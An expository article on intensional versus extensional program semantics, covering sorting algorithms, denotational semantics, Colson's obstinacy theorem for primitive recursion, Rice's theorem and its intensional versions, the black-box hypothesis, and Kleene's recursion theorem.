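# Intensional and Extensional Program Semantics: Meaning as Algorithm or as Input-Output Function

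## What is the difference between what a program computes and how it computes it?

Insertion sort and merge sort are two standard methods for putting a list of numbers in order. Insertion sort takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into its place among those already sorted. Given [5, 2, 4, 1], it builds [5], then [2, 5], then [2, 4, 5], then [1, 2, 4, 5]. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half by the same method, and combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at their fronts. For the same list, the sorted halves are [2, 5] and [1, 4], and the merge takes 1, then 2, then 4, then 5. Both methods produce the same output for every list, but they take different steps to get there, and on long lists merge sort usually makes far fewer comparisons.

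Program semantics is the branch of theoretical computer science that gives mathematical accounts of what programs mean. Anyone who writes such an account has to decide whether a program's meaning includes how it computes its output. An extensional semantics gives two sorting programs with different algorithms the same meaning, because they compute the same function. An intensional semantics records something about how each program reaches its output, so it gives them different meanings.

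### Programs, algorithms and functions

A *program* is a text in a language with fixed rules of execution. A *function*, in the modern mathematical sense, is a set of input-output pairs with exactly one output for each input. An *algorithm* is the procedure a program expresses, more abstract than the text and more specific than the function. Merge sort written in Python and merge sort written in C are two programs for one algorithm; insertion sort is another algorithm for the same function. The *extension* of a program is the function it computes. Its *intension* is whatever an account records about how the program reaches its output, beyond the function itself. (The "whatever" is deliberate, and much of the difficulty of the subject comes from it.)

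"Algorithm" is the hardest of these terms to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes a well-known list of requirements from the computer scientist Donald Knuth: an algorithm is a finite set of rules that halts after finitely many steps, defines each step exactly, has inputs and outputs (possibly none), and uses only operations that a person could in principle carry out with pencil and paper. These requirements help distinguish algorithms from other things, but they don't provide a test for whether two programs express the same algorithm.

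"What" and "how" also depend on the level of description. The same encyclopedia entry describes a series of levels, from a specification ("return the list in ascending order") through an algorithm and a program down to machine code and physical execution. Each level can be realized in many ways at the level below. Merge sort is a "how" relative to the specification and a "what" relative to a Python program that implements it.

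The extensional view has a precise statement:

$$f = g \iff f(x) = g(x) \text{ for every } x.$$

In *Intensionality, Definability and Computation*, Abramsky (2014) compares the principle that functions are equal if they agree on every argument with the axiom that sets are equal if they have the same members. In both cases, the object is determined by how it behaves under the operations that apply to it, which are membership tests for a set and application to an argument for a function.

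### From rules to sets of pairs

The distinction is older than computers. In 1892 the logician Gottlob Frege separated an expression's reference, the thing it stands for, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people needed astronomy to discover this, whereas no one needs astronomy to know that the morning star is the morning star. Kavvos (2017), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, starts from Frege's example and adds one from mathematics. A real number can be built as a sequence of fractions that approaches it, and different sequences may approach the same number. For example, 1, 1.4, 1.41, … and 1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, … both approach the square root of 2. Similarly, different programs can compute the same function, which corresponds to Frege's reference. According to *Intensional Differences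 Between Programming Languages* (2025), the logician Yiannis Moschovakis identified the algorithm with Frege's sense.

Mathematicians, too, once thought of a function as a rule or formula for getting from argument to value. Taylor, in *Practical Foundations of Mathematics*, credits the definition by input-output pairs to Peter Lejeune Dirichlet in 1829, and adds that until 1870 people thought it far too general to be useful. It requires only that each input have an output, even if nobody knows how to find it. In the twentieth century it became the definition that students learn. Abramsky observes that it replaced the older notion of a function as its rule, which nobody had ever adequately formalized.

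The view of functions as rules came back with the λ-calculus, Alonzo Church's notation for functions, in which λx.x+1 is the function that adds one to its argument. *The Calculi of Lambda-Conversion* (Church 1941) defines a function as a "rule of correspondence" and gives two ways to judge whether two functions are the same. Under the first, they are the same if they accept the same arguments and give the same values, and Church calls these functions in extension. Under the second, which gives functions in intension, they can be different because their rules differ in meaning, even if their results are always the same. Church conceded that "difference in meaning" was vague and did not choose one version of it as the true one. He concluded, correctly, that there were "many notions, involving various degrees of intensionality".

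### Two kinds of semantics

An *operational semantics* explains a program by rules for executing it step by step. A *denotational semantics* assigns each program a mathematical object, its denotation, built from the objects assigned to its parts. When executed step by step from a state in which x is 3, the command `x := x + 2` changes x directly to 5, while `x := x + 1; x := x + 1` changes it to 4 and then to 5. In the usual denotational account, each command denotes a function from states to states, and a sequence of commands denotes the composition of their functions. Adding one twice is the same function as adding two, so both commands have the same denotation.

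The denotational approach dates from around 1970. In *Toward a Mathematical Semantics for Computer Languages*, Scott and Strachey wanted to match programs with mathematical entities independently of any particular implementation. They modeled this on how numerals relate to numbers. For example, "7" and "VII" belong to different notations but both denote the number seven.

The common view that operational semantics describes how a program computes and denotational semantics describes what it computes is a fine first guide, but it isn't reliable. Some operational rules relate a program and a starting state directly to a final state. Under such rules, both commands above take 3 to 5, and the intermediate 4 doesn't appear. A denotation can also include more than a plain function, such as a function together with a measure of the resources the program uses, or it can be a strategy in a game.

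A denotational semantics must be *compositional*, which means that the meaning of the whole must come from the meanings of its parts, as the meaning of "7 + 4" comes from those of "7", "4" and "+". This allows the semantics to cover a language's infinitely many programs with one clause for each way of building them. It also means that if two program parts have the same denotation, exchanging one for the other inside a larger program cannot change the larger program's denotation. A programmer who replaces insertion sort with merge sort therefore need not recheck the output of the whole program.

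### Programs that never return

Some computations never end. If we define the factorial by fact(n) = 1 if n = 0, and n × fact(n − 1) otherwise, then fact(3) is 6, but fact(−1) calls fact(−2), which calls fact(−3), and so on forever. Semanticists write fact(−1) = ⊥, where ⊥ is the *undefined value*, the value assigned to a computation that never returns. A caller can't test for ⊥, because the call never returns.

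The symbol also solves a problem about recursion. The definition of fact mentions fact, so how can its meaning come from the meanings of its parts? Let F be the operation that takes any candidate for fact, puts it on the right-hand side of the definition, and returns the function that results. Begin with the function that is ⊥ everywhere. One application of F gives a function with the value 1 at 0 and ⊥ elsewhere; a second adds the value at 1; a third adds the value at 2. The meaning of the definition is the limit of this sequence,

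$$\mathrm{fact} = \bigsqcup_{n} F^{n}(\bot),$$

where the symbol ⨆ says to pool all the input-output pairs that the approximations supply. The limit is the ordinary factorial on 0, 1, 2, … and ⊥ on the negative numbers. It is also a fixed point: applying F to it changes nothing, which is what the recursive definition demanded. The construction uses the recursive definition and yields only a function, so a factorial that counted upwards instead could get exactly the same denotation.

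If ⊥ (nontermination) counts as a possible input, a program's extension can reflect one aspect of how it computes, the order in which it examines its arguments. Abramsky gives the example of two programs for "or", `if a then true else b` and `if b then true else a`. They agree on the ordinary truth values, but when a is true and b is ⊥, the first returns true and the second never returns.

### What a surrounding program can detect

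A *higher-order function* is a function that takes other functions as arguments, such as twice, where twice(f)(x) = f(f(x)). Church's example from calculus is the integral from 0 to 1, which takes a function and gives a number. Sorting routines in programming libraries are often higher-order too, because the caller supplies the comparison. This means that the two sorts in the opening example can behave differently if the comparison is faulty. Suppose it works normally except that it never returns when comparing 1 with 5. On the list 5, 2, 4, 1, an insertion sort that looks for each number's place from the large end downwards compares 1 with 5 and hangs. Merge sort never compares those two numbers, so it finishes. The two sorts therefore compute the same function of a list when the comparison is fixed and well-behaved, but different functions when the input also includes an arbitrary comparison.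 Whether programs differ in what they compute or only in how they compute it depends partly on what one counts as input.

Two program parts are *observationally equivalent* when no surrounding program in the language can distinguish them. For example, x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1 are observationally equivalent for whole numbers without a size limit. Equivalence depends on what the language can observe. Insertion sort and merge sort, with the comparison operation built into each, are observationally equivalent in a language that has no way to measure time or memory. If the language gains an instruction that reads a clock, a surrounding program can distinguish them by timing them. Escardo, in lectures on program equivalence, describes the usual aim as finding when programs are the same "for all purposes, except time and space efficiency", and notes that some kinds of semantics consider efficiency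 too.

A semantics is *fully abstract* if it gives two program parts the same meaning exactly when they are observationally equivalent. A semantics that gave every program the same denotation would be too coarse, since returning 0 is observably different from returning 1. One that included running time in the denotation would be too fine for a language whose programs can't measure time.

Denotations can be too fine even when they are just functions. Abramsky's account uses a function called "parallel or", which returns true whenever either argument is true, even if the other is ⊥. The standard denotational model contains this function, but a language that evaluates one thing at a time cannot define it, because a program has to examine one of its arguments first and gets stuck if that one is ⊥. Suppose two higher-order functions give different results only when their argument is parallel or.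 No surrounding program can supply that argument, so they are observationally equivalent, yet the model gives them different denotations. The fact that programs in the language run one step at a time therefore matters even to someone who cares only about what they compute.

### Is there a theory of intension?

Kavvos defines "intensional" as working at a finer level than some equality chosen beforehand as the extensional one, and arranges the possibilities on a scale. Observational equivalence is at the coarse end. A finer equivalence also takes account of the resources a program consumes, as the study of computational complexity requires, and so distinguishes two sorting programs that produce the same output but use different resources. Identity of the program text is at the fine end. Kavvos's example at this level is a computer virus that looks for certain patterns in the code it infects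 and ignores what that code does.

This is useful, but it defines intensionality by what it isn't. Abramsky complains that extensionality has precise axioms with a clear meaning, while intensionality is a "loose baggy monster" into which people can put all sorts of notions. Abramsky asks whether intensionality is only a failure to satisfy the extensional axioms or whether it can be described positively. A positive theory would have to specify which features of a computation count and when two ways of computing are the same. Church's remark about degrees suggests that there may be several such theories, each suited to a different purpose.

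One reason to want an account of how programs compute is that, as Abramsky points out, computability itself is not visible in input-output pairs. A function is computable if some process computes it, and the pairs contain no process. Even the theory of what is computable therefore starts from a notion of how it is computed. Turing machines and the λ-calculus pick out the same class of computable functions by very different processes, and there is no good reason to treat either as the canonical one.

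Philosophers of language use "intensional" differently, for what depends on a thing's extension across all possible worlds. By that standard x + 1 and (x + 2) − 1 do not differ, because arithmetic is the same in every world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) uses "hyperintensional" for a concept of function that can still distinguish them. "Intensional type theory" refers to a family of formal logics in which two functions that agree on every argument cannot always be proved equal. Paulson (2024), in *Introduction to the λ-calculus*, attributes this feature to most dependent type theories and regards it as a serious limitation.

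### A neural network as a program

A trained neural network is a program in the sense used here, although nobody writes its code. Its designers fix the rules of execution, and the code is a long list of numbers called weights. The input is a list of numbers that passes through a series of layers. In the simplest design, each layer computes h = max(0, Wx + b), where x is the list it receives, W is a table of weights, b is a list of offsets (also part of the code), and the maximum turns every negative entry into zero. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. The last layer usually omits the maximum and produces a score for each possible answer, which in a language model is a word or piece of a word that could come next. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them little by little until the scores fit a large set of examples. The network's extension is the function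 from inputs to scores. To study its intension, an engineer with access to the network can print every weight and activation, but the printout doesn't label any step as a comparison or a merge. Differences in code can also be trivial, as when a programmer renames a variable. For example, swapping two positions within a layer, along with all the weights leading into and out of them, changes the list of weights but leaves every output score the same.

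## Can two languages compute the same functions but not by the same algorithms?

Textbooks call Turing machines and the λ-calculus equivalent because they compute the same functions. This compares them only by extension, so two equivalent languages could still differ in the algorithms their programs can carry out. Researchers have proved that some pairs of languages do differ in this way. The clearest case involves finding the smaller of two whole numbers. In 1989 the computer scientist Loïc Colson proved that a standard language of arithmetic can compute this minimum, but not by the obvious method.

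The obvious method removes one from each number in turn until one of them runs out. Given 3 and 1,000, it stops after about three rounds, without ever finding out how big 1,000 is. As equations:

$$\min(0,m)=0,\qquad \min(n+1,0)=0,\qquad \min(n+1,m+1)=\min(n,m)+1.$$

The number of steps is proportional to the minimum. (Numbers are in unary notation here. 3 is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0, and a program can examine a number only by checking whether it is 0 or one more than something else.)

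### Primitive recursion

The language in Colson's theorem is *primitive recursion*. Its basic functions are the constants, the function that adds one, and the functions that pick out one of their arguments. Programs combine these by composition, which feeds the results of some functions into another, and by a restricted form of recursion that defines f from two functions g and h already available:

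$$f(0,y)=g(y),\qquad f(n+1,y)=h(n,\,f(n,y),\,y).$$

For addition, g returns y and h adds one to the recursive result. Every program in the language stops because n counts down to zero. In programming terms, the number of passes through each loop is fixed before the loop starts. The language can't express every computable function, but it leaves out few that matter in practice. David (1993), in *Un algorithme primitif récursif pour la fonction Inf*, points out that it includes every function whose computing time has a reasonable bound.

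In the recursion scheme, y enters the recursive call unchanged. The obvious method for the minimum needs both numbers to shrink, so it doesn't fit. This isn't yet a proof, since some cleverer arrangement might have the same effect. The usual primitive recursive program, which David also gives, goes through subtraction. With pred(0) = 0 and pred(n + 1) = n, it is

$$\mathrm{dif}(0,n)=n,\qquad \mathrm{dif}(m+1,n)=\mathrm{pred}(\mathrm{dif}(m,n)),$$

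$$\min(n,m)= n \text{ if } \mathrm{dif}(m,n)=0, \text{ and } m \text{ otherwise}.$$

Here dif(m, n) subtracts m from n, stopping at zero. How long this takes depends partly on the order of evaluation. *Call-by-value* evaluation computes every argument completely before applying a function to it. *Call-by-name* evaluation, which Colson studied, starts with the outermost function and computes an argument only when the calculation needs it, and only as far as needed. If each use of an equation counts as one step, min(1000, 3) takes 9 steps under call-by-name, since dif unfolds three times and three predecessors bring 1,000 down to 997, which isn't zero. But min(3, 1000) takes 2,003 steps, because dif unfolds a thousand times and a thousand predecessors follow, 997 of them applied to 0. Exchanging the roles of the two numbers makes min(1000, 3) the slow case instead, and a program can't pick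 the faster version in advance without knowing which number is smaller.

### Ultimate obstinacy

Colson's proof uses numbers that are only partly known. The expression 1 + 1 + ⊥ stands for a number that is at least two, where ⊥ marks the part still unknown. One more check turns it into 1 + 1 + 0, which is 2, or into 1 + 1 + 1 + ⊥. If every check adds another 1, the limit is an infinite number 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which a program can read forever.

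Two algorithms for the same function can give different outputs on such inputs. Given 3 and 1 + 1 + ⊥, the obvious method produces 1 + 1 + ⊥ before it gets stuck. The subtraction program produces only ⊥, because it has to count the second number down to zero before it returns anything.

Colson proved that primitive recursive programs have the property of *ultimate obstinacy*, meaning that in any infinite run, the program eventually reads only one of its arguments. Curien (2017), in *Sequential interactive behaviour of recursive program schemes*, proves this by describing each program as a plan for which piece of which input to read next, then working up from the basic functions. Constants read nothing, and the other basic functions read one argument each. Now suppose f is applied to the results of several functions g₁, …, gₖ and the run never ends. If f is stuck waiting for a piece of some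 gᵢ's output, then gᵢ is running forever and, being obstinate, eventually reads only one argument. If f itself runs forever, it eventually reads only one of its own inputs, so from then on only the corresponding gᵢ reads anything, and it too eventually reads only one argument.

Recursion takes more cases. If h settles on the parameter y, so does f. If h settles on n, then f keeps reading the number it is counting down. The interesting case is the one where h settles on the recursive result. A second copy of h has to supply that result, a third copy has to supply the second, and each new copy must first check whether the count has run out. So f again keeps reading the number it counts down. (When that number is finite, there are finitely many copies, and the recursion is just a long composition.)

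The obvious method for computing the minimum alternates forever between two infinite numbers, so it isn't obstinate, and no primitive recursive program can use it. Primitive recursive programs can't match its running time either. Given two infinite numbers, a primitive recursive program for the minimum can't stop with a finite answer, because it would then return that answer for all large enough pairs. So it reads forever, and eventually it reads only one number, say the second. Let b be the number of units it removes from the first number in the whole run. If the first number is instead b and the second is a much larger finite number m, the program runs exactly as before until it reaches the end of the second number. It therefore takes at least m steps, although the minimum is only b. Since m can be made as large as we like while b stays fixed, no function of the minimum bounds the running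 time.

For the subtraction program, b is 0, and the problem already appears with min(3, 1000). Another program could alternate between the two arguments for ten rounds before settling on one. It would compute min(3, 1000) quickly, but min(10, m) would still take at least m steps with the arguments in the bad order.

### What brings the algorithm back

A small change to the recursion scheme, letting the parameter vary from one recursive call to the next, is enough. Then min(n + 1, m) can be defined as 0 if m = 0 and as min(n, pred(m)) + 1 otherwise. This definition reads the two numbers alternately, and it takes time proportional to the minimum as long as the evaluator stores each predecessor instead of recomputing it. Valarcher (1996), in *Intensionality versus extensionality and Primitive Recursion*, compared plain primitive recursion with versions that allow varying parameters or lists,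 and proved that the three don't compute in the same way.

Colson showed that higher-order recursion also works. Let M(0) be the function that always returns 0, and let M(n + 1) be the function that returns 0 at 0 and M(n)(k) + 1 at k + 1. The recursion is on n alone, but each stage produces a function, which can be applied to a smaller second number.

Colson found a program that uses lists to compute the minimum of two numbers in time proportional to the square of the minimum, and conjectured that nothing faster was possible. The reasoning was that a program can keep its place in only one number, so it has to start again from the beginning each time it returns to the other. David refuted the conjecture with a program that compares both numbers with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For 3 and 1,000, both exceed 1 and 2, but only 1,000 exceeds 4, so the answer is 3. If both numbers stop exceeding the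 power of two at the same stage, they are within a factor of about two of each other, and the subtraction program can find the minimum. Because the powers double, the last comparisons take most of the time, and the total time is proportional to the minimum (with a constant of about 30, according to David's computer runs).

So lists restore the running time, but David's program isn't the alternating algorithm, because it still starts again from the beginning at each new power of two. David's later paper, *On the asymptotic behaviour of primitive recursive algorithms*, proves that primitive recursion over any kind of data has a weaker "backtracking property", even where ultimate obstinacy fails.

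### Call-by-value and the early exit

Under call-by-value the limits are tighter. Moschovakis, in *On Primitive Recursive Algorithms and the Greatest Common Divisor Function*, proves a theorem due to Daniel Fredholm that a primitive recursive program either computes something trivial (a constant, or one argument plus a constant) or has some argument xᵢ such that every run takes at least xᵢ steps. The proof simplifies the program by replacing each recursion that counts down from a known constant with its unrolled steps, a process that must end. If no recursion remains, the program can only add one to a constant or an argument some number of times, so the function is trivial. If a recursion remains, an innermost one counts down from an argument plus a constant, and call-by-value evaluation must carry out the whole count. The minimum function isn't trivial, so at least one of min(1, 1000) and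 min(1000, 1) takes at least 1,000 steps, even if the program alternates for a while first.

Colson and Fredholm showed that under call-by-value, neither lists nor higher-order recursion brings back the obvious method. In *On the expressive power of the Loop language* (2005), Crolard, Lacas and Valarcher extended the higher-order result to a language with pairs and a one-step predecessor. The higher-order program M relies on leaving M(n) unevaluated until it has a number to work on, but call-by-value recursion builds M(0), M(1), …, M(n) in full before using the last one. The algorithms available in a language therefore depend on its evaluation order as well as the constructs it provides.

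Crolard and colleagues used their result to show that the Loop language, a small imperative language with assignments and fixed-length loops, has no program that computes the minimum of two numbers in time proportional to that minimum. *A representation theorem for primitive recursive algorithms* (Andary, Patrou and Valarcher, 2010) gives a typical attempt. The program loops x₁ times, subtracts one from a copy of x₂ on each pass, and changes its answer from x₁ to x₂ if the copy reaches zero. It makes three passes when x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1,000, but 1,000 passes when the values are swapped, even though it has the answer after the third.

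Andary and colleagues then add a single command, `exit`, which stops the program at once. The 997 idle passes disappear, and the time is proportional to the minimum whichever number comes first. Yet `exit` adds no new functions. A program without it can set a flag instead and make every later command check the flag and do nothing, which gives the same output after a lot of idle looping. So here are two languages that compute exactly the same functions, and only one of them can find a minimum in the natural time. The extended language can do much more than that. Andary and colleagues prove that for every algorithm whose running time is itself a primitive recursive function, it has a program that takes at most a constant multiple of the algorithm's steps. (They define "algorithm" by abstract state machines, a formal model due to Yuri Gurevich, with adding and subtracting one as the arithmetic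 operations.)

Unary counting is an odd way to compute a minimum, and a language with a built-in "less than" can do it in a few steps. Is the gap just an effect of poor basic operations? Moschovakis allowed addition, subtraction, halving, and tests for parity, equality and order, all at unit cost, and found a gap for greatest common divisors instead. Stein's algorithm halves even numbers and subtracts the smaller of two odd ones from the larger, so gcd(12, 18) becomes 2 × gcd(6, 9), then 2 × gcd(3, 9), 2 × gcd(3, 6), 2 × gcd(3, 3), and finally 6. Its time is proportional to the sum of the two numbers' logarithms. Any primitive recursive program built from the same operations needs, for infinitely many pairs, time at least proportional to the sum of the numbers themselves, which is exponentially worse. (Lou van den Dries later proved a limit of this kind for greatest common divisors when the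 remainder operation of Euclid's algorithm is available too.)

### Palindromes on one tape and two

A more familiar example is the difference between one-tape and two-tape Turing machines, which compute the same functions. A Turing machine has finitely many internal states and a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time on an endless tape. To check whether a word is a palindrome, a one-tape machine can compare the first and last letters, erase them, and repeat. For a word of 1,000 letters, the head travels about 500,000 squares. A machine with two tapes, each with its own head, can copy the word to the second tape, rewind one head, and run the heads in opposite directions while comparing letters, which takes about 3,000 steps. The time these methods take grows quadratically with the length of the word on one tape and linearly on two.

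F. C. Hennie proved in 1965 that no one-tape machine can avoid this. It is enough to consider palindromes made of n letters, then n zeros as filler, then the same n letters reversed. At any point in the filler, the machine can carry information across only in its internal state, so what it does on one side depends on the other side only through the sequence of states in which it crosses that point. If two different words gave the same sequence at the same point, the machine would also accept the left part of one joined to the right part of the other, which isn't a palindrome. With two letters, there are 2ⁿ such words, so there must be 2ⁿ different sequences at each point, and most of them must have length at least proportional to n. This holds at each of about n points, so some words take time proportional to n².

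### How much slowdown to allow

If two languages compute the same functions, any program in one can be translated into a program in the other with the same outputs. Often the translation also imitates the original run, as when a one-tape machine simulates two tapes or a flag stands in for `exit`. Whether the second language then "has" the algorithm depends on how much slowdown one accepts. A one-tape machine can't carry out the two-tape method for palindromes if only a constant factor is allowed, as Andary and colleagues require, but it can if polynomial slowdowns are ignored, as they often are in complexity theory. Colson's gap is harder to dismiss, because no plain primitive recursive program computes the minimum in time bounded by any function of the obvious method's time.

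One could therefore call the range of algorithms that a language can carry out within some agreed slowdown its *intensional expressiveness*. Lower bounds on time are good evidence that a language lacks an algorithm, but a matching time doesn't show that it has the algorithm, as David's example of powers of two shows. The answer also depends on each language's basic operations. Moschovakis notes in *Elementary Recursive Algorithms* that any computation by iteration (repeating a step that updates a state) can also be done by recursion from the same basic operations, but that for some choices of data and operations the reverse fails unless one adds more of them. In those cases iteration and recursion don't compute the same functions, so a claim that they are equivalent has to specify the operations.

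## What does reading a program's code reveal that running it does not?

The subtraction program and the alternating program for the minimum return the same number for every pair of inputs. Someone who sees only the outputs can't tell them apart, but anyone who reads their code can. Abramsky distinguishes these two kinds of access. In any finite computation, a caller sees only finitely many input-output pairs. Someone who has the code can also count its symbols, edit it, or give it to an interpreter, a program that runs other programs.

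A program's code reveals at least as much as calling it does, because an interpreter can run the code on any input. Code also gives more control, since a caller has to wait for a call that never returns, while an interpreter can stop after 100 steps or alternate between two computations, which is enough to compute the parallel-or function. And code can settle questions that no number of calls can. A program that has returned 0 for a million inputs might return 1 for the next, but if its whole code is `return 0`, we know it returns 0 for every input.

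### Rice's theorem

Most programs are harder to read than that, and there is no general method for reading them. Rice's theorem (1953) implies that no program can take arbitrary code and always decide correctly whether the function it computes returns 0 for every input. The same is true of any other property that some computable functions have and others lack.

The proof starts from Alan Turing's halting problem. Suppose a program H could decide, for any program p and input x, whether p halts on x. Then one could use H to write a program D that takes a program p, runs forever if p halts when given its own text, and halts otherwise. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it didn't halt, so H can't exist.

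Suppose a program R decides some property of the functions that programs compute. Assume that the function that is ⊥ everywhere lacks the property (otherwise, use the opposite property), and let g be a program whose function has it. For any program p and input x, write a program q that, on input y, runs p on x, ignores the result, and then runs g on y. If p halts on x, q computes the same function as g, which has the property. If p doesn't halt on x, q never returns anything, so its function lacks the property. Applying R to q would therefore decide whether p halts on x, which is impossible.

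By Rice's theorem, most properties of the functions that programs compute are undecidable, meaning that no single method can decide them for all programs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out that the theorem still allows particular cases to be decided.

Some properties of the run, by contrast, are easy to decide. We can find out whether a program halts within 100 steps on the input 7 by running it for 100 steps. Rice's theorem doesn't apply because this isn't a property of the function, since adding 200 idle steps at the start can change the answer without changing the function the program computes. We can even decide whether a Turing machine halts within 100 steps on *every* input. There are infinitely many inputs, but the head can reach only about 100 squares in that time, so there are only finitely many cases to check.

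Some intensional properties are undecidable too, as the computer scientist Andrea Asperti showed in a 2008 paper on the intensional content of Rice's theorem. The original theorem covers "some program computes this function in linear time", which is a property of the function, but not "this program runs in linear time", since another program for the same function may be slower. Asperti considered properties that depend only on the function a program computes and on its running time (or memory use), ignoring constant factors. Any such property is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do.

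The proof above needs almost no change. Let g be a program with the property, and assume that programs that never halt lack it. If p halts on x, then q does a fixed amount of extra work and then behaves exactly like g, so its running time grows at the same rate as g's. If p doesn't halt on x, q never halts either. So no program can decide, for every piece of code, whether that code sorts a list of n numbers in time proportional to n log n. The argument doesn't apply to the 100-step limit, because a fixed amount of extra work can push a program past that limit. *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem* (Moyen and Simonsen, 2019) proves a generalization about equivalence classes of programs, from which many results on time and space follow easily.

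### Operations that respect the function

Instead of a yes-or-no answer, an operation on code may produce another program. Call the operation F extensional if, whenever two programs compute the same function, F turns them into programs that again compute the same function. F is free to inspect the text along the way. In 1955 John Myhill and John Shepherdson proved that this freedom gains it very little. If F(f) is the function that results from a program for f, then

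$$F(f)(x)=y \iff F(\theta)(x)=y \text{ for some finite } \theta\subseteq f,$$

where θ is a table of finitely many input-output pairs of f. Each output of F(f) therefore depends on a finite part of f, which is also all that a caller could have seen.

To see why, suppose that F(f)(x) = y but that no finite part of f is enough to produce this output. For any program p with a fixed input, we can write a program q that, on input n, runs p for n steps. If p hasn't halted by then, q returns f(n). Otherwise, q loops forever. If p never halts, q computes f, so applying F to q gives y at x. If p halts after t steps, q computes only the values f(0), …, f(t − 1), a finite part of f, so F doesn't give y at x. If we got the output y, we would therefore know that p never halts. If p does halt, we would find out by running it, so alternating between the two computations would solve the halting problem.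 A similar construction shows that adding pairs to f never changes an output F already gives.

An operation that isn't extensional can report more. Kavvos gives the example of measuring how much of its argument a program uses. Suppose one program takes a function f and returns f(0), and another returns f(0) + f(5) − f(5). They agree on every f that always returns. If we run them on the function that is 0 everywhere, the largest arguments they pass to it are 0 and 5, respectively. Either number is a safe bound because changing f beyond it makes no difference, but no extensional operation can supply such a bound for every program. In a language with side effects, a caller can also get a bound without reading the code, by passing in a function that secretly records the largest argument it receives.

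### A bound on length

Hoyrup and Rojas (2014), in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute*, compare a machine that receives a program for f with one that receives the values of f on an endless tape. If f returns a value for every input and the machine must always decide whether f has some property, then by a theorem of Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield, the machine can do no better with the program than run it. But Richard Friedberg showed in 1958 that code can help when the machine only has to confirm the property, which means stopping if it holds and possibly running forever if it doesn't.

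Suppose we call a number compressible if some program less than half as long prints it, with both written in binary. The number 2¹⁰⁰⁰ is compressible, but most long numbers aren't, because there are far fewer short programs than long numbers. One property a function can have is that it is either 0 everywhere or has its first nonzero value at a compressible position. The function that is 0 everywhere has this property, but nobody can confirm that from its values alone, because after any finite number of zeros a nonzero value might still turn up at an incompressible position.

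With a program for f of length k, it can be done. Add a few instructions that run the program on 0, 1, 2, … until a nonzero value appears and then print the position. Call the length of the new program k + c. If f is 0 at every position with at most 2(k + c) binary digits, any later first nonzero position is more than twice as long as the program that prints it, and is therefore compressible. The property holds whether or not such a position exists. (If a nonzero value appears earlier, one searches for a short program that prints its position, running all the candidates in alternation.)

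Apart from the values of f, this argument uses only the length of the code. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that, across a wide range of problems, a program for an object provides exactly as much usable information as the object itself together with any upper bound on the length of its shortest program. There are exceptions, involving outputs more complicated than yes or no, where the program provides strictly more information than the object and the bound.

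### When time is limited

These theorems put no limit on computing time. When time is limited, the same question can be asked about Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that take a fixed number n of bits. Every property of a circuit's function can be decided by trying all 2ⁿ inputs, but this takes too long when n is large. *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) studies the *black-box hypothesis*, which states that any property of the function that can be decided efficiently from the circuit can also be decided efficiently by running it on chosen inputs, given an upper bound on its size. The size bound is the same kind of extra information that Hoyrup and Rojas found.

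Impagliazzo and colleagues note that if the hypothesis is true, then P ≠ NP. If P were equal to NP, a fast program could read a circuit and determine whether any input makes it output 1, whereas a caller that can only run the circuit might have to try nearly all 2ⁿ inputs to find one. The paper conjectures that the hypothesis is false only if this problem, circuit satisfiability, is easy.

Cryptographers have nevertheless found programs whose code, however it is written, reveals more than running them does. Let a and b be long random passwords. Program C returns b if its input is a, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes the text of another program, runs that program on input a for a limited time, and returns 1 if the result is b. Someone who can only run C and D has practically no chance of guessing a, so they can't in practice tell C from a program that always returns 0. Someone who has the text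 of C, however scrambled, can give it to D and get 1. This doesn't refute the black-box hypothesis. If D is replaced by an arbitrary program, the result of giving it C's text may depend on how C is written, so this test doesn't in general decide a property of functions.

### Programs that use their own code

If programs can take code as input, they can also work with their own. The following Python program prints exactly its own text:

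```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program, with a gap marked `%r`. The second line fills the gap with a quotation of the template and prints the result. (The `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` comes out as a single `%`.)

Kleene's *second recursion theorem* (1938) generalizes the trick. For every computable function f of two arguments there is a program e such that, for every input y,

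$$e(y) = f(e,y).$$

In the equation e(y) = f(e, y), e runs on the left side, and its text is data on the right. To prove that such an e exists, let S(p, x) be the text of p with its first input fixed as x. Let p be a program that takes x and y and computes f(S(x, x), y), and let e be S(p, p). Running e on y is the same as running p on p and y, which gives f(S(p, p), y), or f(e, y). Here p is the template, and S(p, p) is the template filled with its own text.

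Ordinary recursion, as in the factorial, is the special case in which f only runs the text. But f can also measure or edit the text, which gives a short proof of Rice's theorem. If R decided a property that g has and the everywhere-⊥ function lacks, one could write a program that applies R to its own text, loops forever if the answer is yes, and behaves like g if the answer is no. R would be wrong about this program either way. Another consequence, in a form due to Hartley Rogers, is that for every computable transformation of program texts, some program computes the same function after the transformation as before.

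Abramsky finds it strange that computer science makes so little use of the theorem. He suggests that software is hard enough to get right when programs only call each other. Kavvos wanted a programming language in which operations on code are safe.

The difficulty is quotation, the step from a value to its text. Suppose a language had an operation `quote` such that quote(2) is the text "2" and quote(1 + 1) is the text "1 + 1". Since 1 + 1 equals 2, replacing one with the other should not change the result, but here it does. Kavvos cites a theorem by Mitchell Wand (1998) that in a λ-calculus with such an operation, two expressions are observationally equivalent only if their texts are identical, apart from the names of bound variables. If a programmer replaced a piece of code with a better one, some surrounding program could therefore always detect the change.

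The opposite step, from text to value, causes no such trouble, since it only runs the code. Kavvos's language, Intensional PCF, uses types to allow this step and forbid the reverse. If A is a type of values, □A is the type of code for such values. One operation runs code, going from □A to A, and another joins code for a function to code for its argument. No general operation goes from A to □A. A programmer may write `box M`, the code of M, only if every variable M uses from outside itself stands for code. If x stands for a number, `box (x + 1)` is illegal, because x supplies only a number and no text to insert.

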